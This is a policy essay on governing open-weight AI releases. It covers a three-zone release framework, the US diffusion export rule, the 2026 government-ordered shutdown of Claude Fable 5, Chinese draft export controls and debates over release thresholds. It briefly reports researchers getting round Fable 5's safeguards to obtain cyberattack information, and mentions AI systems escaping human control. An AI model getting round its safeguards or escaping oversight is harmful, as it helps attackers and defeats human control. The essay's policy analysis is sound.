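Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on monitoring or account bans, so these models should count as too dangerous to release at a lower level of ability than closed ones. If hospitals and software companies improve their defences, a model that was once too dangerous to release might become acceptable.

Developers would then sort their models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | Release |
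|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions with safeguards removed | Full weights, with documentation and later monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | In stages, to approved users, or through a hosted service while the developer evaluates the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a defined line, for example in biological or hacking ability | Suspended until the developer reassesses it |

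If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, only others can still act, for example by removing it from download sites or improving defences.

The framework is voluntary, and the developer makes the decision. Its four dimensions have no common scale, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It recommends the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the closed frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and lighter treatment for those well below it. Open models that stay half a year behind the frontier could therefore keep getting lighter treatment even as their abilities grew. Tse and colleagues recognise that risk can accumulate and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically, but they set no level at which lighter treatment has to end.

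### Export rules for models

On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, BIS issued a rule that would have put some model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The main test was whether training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms from close allies. Freely available weights were exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

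The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the threshold. This made sense, since controlling a closed model achieves little if a better one is free to download. But it meant that a foreign developer could narrow American controls by publishing a strong enough model. Regulators would also have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, and analysts using different tests often disagree about that.

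By Epoch AI's estimates, neither R1 nor o1 would have met the computing threshold, so the rule was aimed at future models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its staff not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS promised a replacement.

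In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan went further in favour of open models, saying that the government should support them. It called the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". The stated reasons were partly commercial, since start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, and partly strategic, since American open models could become a world standard. The plan proposed giving start-ups and universities better access to computing and helping small businesses adopt open models.

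#### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Less than a year later, the same administration's export controls led Anthropic to take a closed model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

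*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI timeline, reports that the order came after Amazon researchers got information from Fable 5 about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow way round the safeguards, which revealed minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The government did not explain its concern in the letter, so Anthropic's account is hard to check. After Anthropic added safeguards, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

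Z.AI released GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was offline. Subscribers got it on 13 June, and anyone could download the weights from 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.AI promised "no regional limits" in the model card, which Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* reproduces. Z.AI may have chosen that wording in response to the American order, but it could not have trained the model in four days.

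CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, so it was not an equivalent replacement. More importantly, governments had less control over it. One letter was enough to remove an American company's closed model worldwide within hours. A similar letter to Z.AI would have had no force in China, and even the Chinese government could not have recalled copies that had already been downloaded.

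The order may also have made foreign customers more interested in models they can keep. DeepLearning.AI expects countries that lose access to American models to develop their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

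#### China's draft controls

China has more direct power over Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' access through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

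The draft could therefore give Beijing a say over future releases of weights without affecting models that people have already downloaded. The simpler licensing suggests that China wants most open releases to continue. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. How much the controls would restrict open-weight models depends on the final list and on how readily the ministry grants licences.

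### Restrictions on use

American officials cannot prevent a Chinese release, but they can regulate what American organisations do with it. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered publishing advice against using the models and adding their developers to the Entity List, which would require a licence for dealings with them. By mid-October 2026 they had not added any developer to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

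In November, AsiaOne reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder plan, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb responded that it mostly uses American models and runs a few Chinese ones through approved American hosts, which keeps its data separate.

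That arrangement addresses only one of the risks. The House investigation that began in April covers both hosted and open-weight Chinese systems, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). John Moolenaar, one of the two chairs leading it, told Reuters that some risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Those would include hidden flaws or biases in the weights and dependence on a foreign supplier for better versions.

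The chairs' November report proposes barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record. A government can enforce such a ban through contracts and audits, but it would still need to know which models its suppliers use, and that can be hard to find out. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters substantially retrained Qwen. Reuters found in September that even a US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

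None of these measures would do much about crime, because a criminal with a private copy of a model will ignore disclosure rules. Trump's June order has a more relevant provision, which tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies whatever model they use, but only after an attack and only if investigators can find and reach the attacker.

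### The case for restricting release above a threshold

Some people want to keep models above a certain level of danger out of general circulation. Toner cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as unusually clear advocates. They argue that AI could soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would certainly try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers.

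Toner accepts most of the premises but not the conclusion. She argues that because each ability gets cheaper to reproduce, the authorities would have to watch a growing number of people with smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the related point that nuclear controls were costly, but states could partly enforce them because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

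Advocates of a threshold can answer that a temporary restriction is still worthwhile for threats with no good defence. Toner agrees with limited delays but objects to a policy that promises to prevent access indefinitely.

### The case for permitting release

In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Supporters argue that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own systems, and that open release keeps a few companies or governments from controlling a powerful technology. Tse and colleagues list both among the benefits of openness, along with research and better support for less common languages.

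The Fable 5 shutdown supports the argument about power, because one government department cut off customers around the world. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after closed models had refused to help, which supports the argument about defence.

The signatories also have a commercial interest in open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) points out that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. They include chipmakers, server vendors and cloud operators, which profit when customers run their own models. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but a more serious objection is that attackers get the same model on the same day, and small organisations are slow to install fixes.

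### The case for using the preparation window

Toner's alternative starts from the assumption that dangerous abilities will spread. She calls the time between their appearance in frontier models and their wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier version of the argument, urging more work on adaptation to complement controls on the models.

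For hacking, Toner suggests training the people who run infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after large attacks. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as illustrations because she is not an expert in either field.

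Governments can lengthen the window at either end. They can delay the spread of an ability, or forecast it earlier so that work starts sooner. If defenders see an ability coming $f$ months before the first closed model has it, and open models follow $L$ months after that model, the window is

$$W = f + L$$

A defence is ready in time only if defenders can put it in place within the warning period plus the lag before open-weight models catch up. Three months' warning and a six-month lag give them nine months, which is enough to scan and repair a widely used program, but probably not to replace old equipment in every water company.

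Toner admits that the window for adapting may be too short, and that better techniques could suddenly make already public models more dangerous. Z.AI improved GLM-5.2 through post-training, which shows how this can happen. Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### When one country restricts and another publishes

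A country might forbid its developers to publish a model with a dangerous ability, and a developer in another country might publish an equivalent one six months later.

A threshold policy gains up to six months in this case. After that, it binds only A's developers, while anyone can download B's model. A could ban its banks and hospitals from using the foreign model, but it couldn't stop criminals from using it. To contain the ability for longer, A would need B's agreement or some way of slowing B's developers. A threshold in one country therefore only delays access, so its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

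Supporters of open release can fairly say that from the seventh month A has lost influence and business without stopping the ability from spreading. But they still have to justify publishing at the start, which would have given attackers the model six months earlier. Helping defenders is a weak reason to publish, because A could give the model to trusted defenders privately. The argument about power is stronger, because somebody has to choose those defenders, and small organisations and foreigners are likely to be left out.

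The case suits Toner's position best, because she expects B's release and plans for it. But her approach fails if A restricts the model and then does nothing, or keeps it so secret that defenders can't use it.

Something similar happened in 2026, with a company in the role of country A. In April, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. About five months later, according to Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 made a comparable ability to write exploits publicly available. Defenders had used those months to find thousands of flaws, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that software developers were still publishing some fixes before users could install them.
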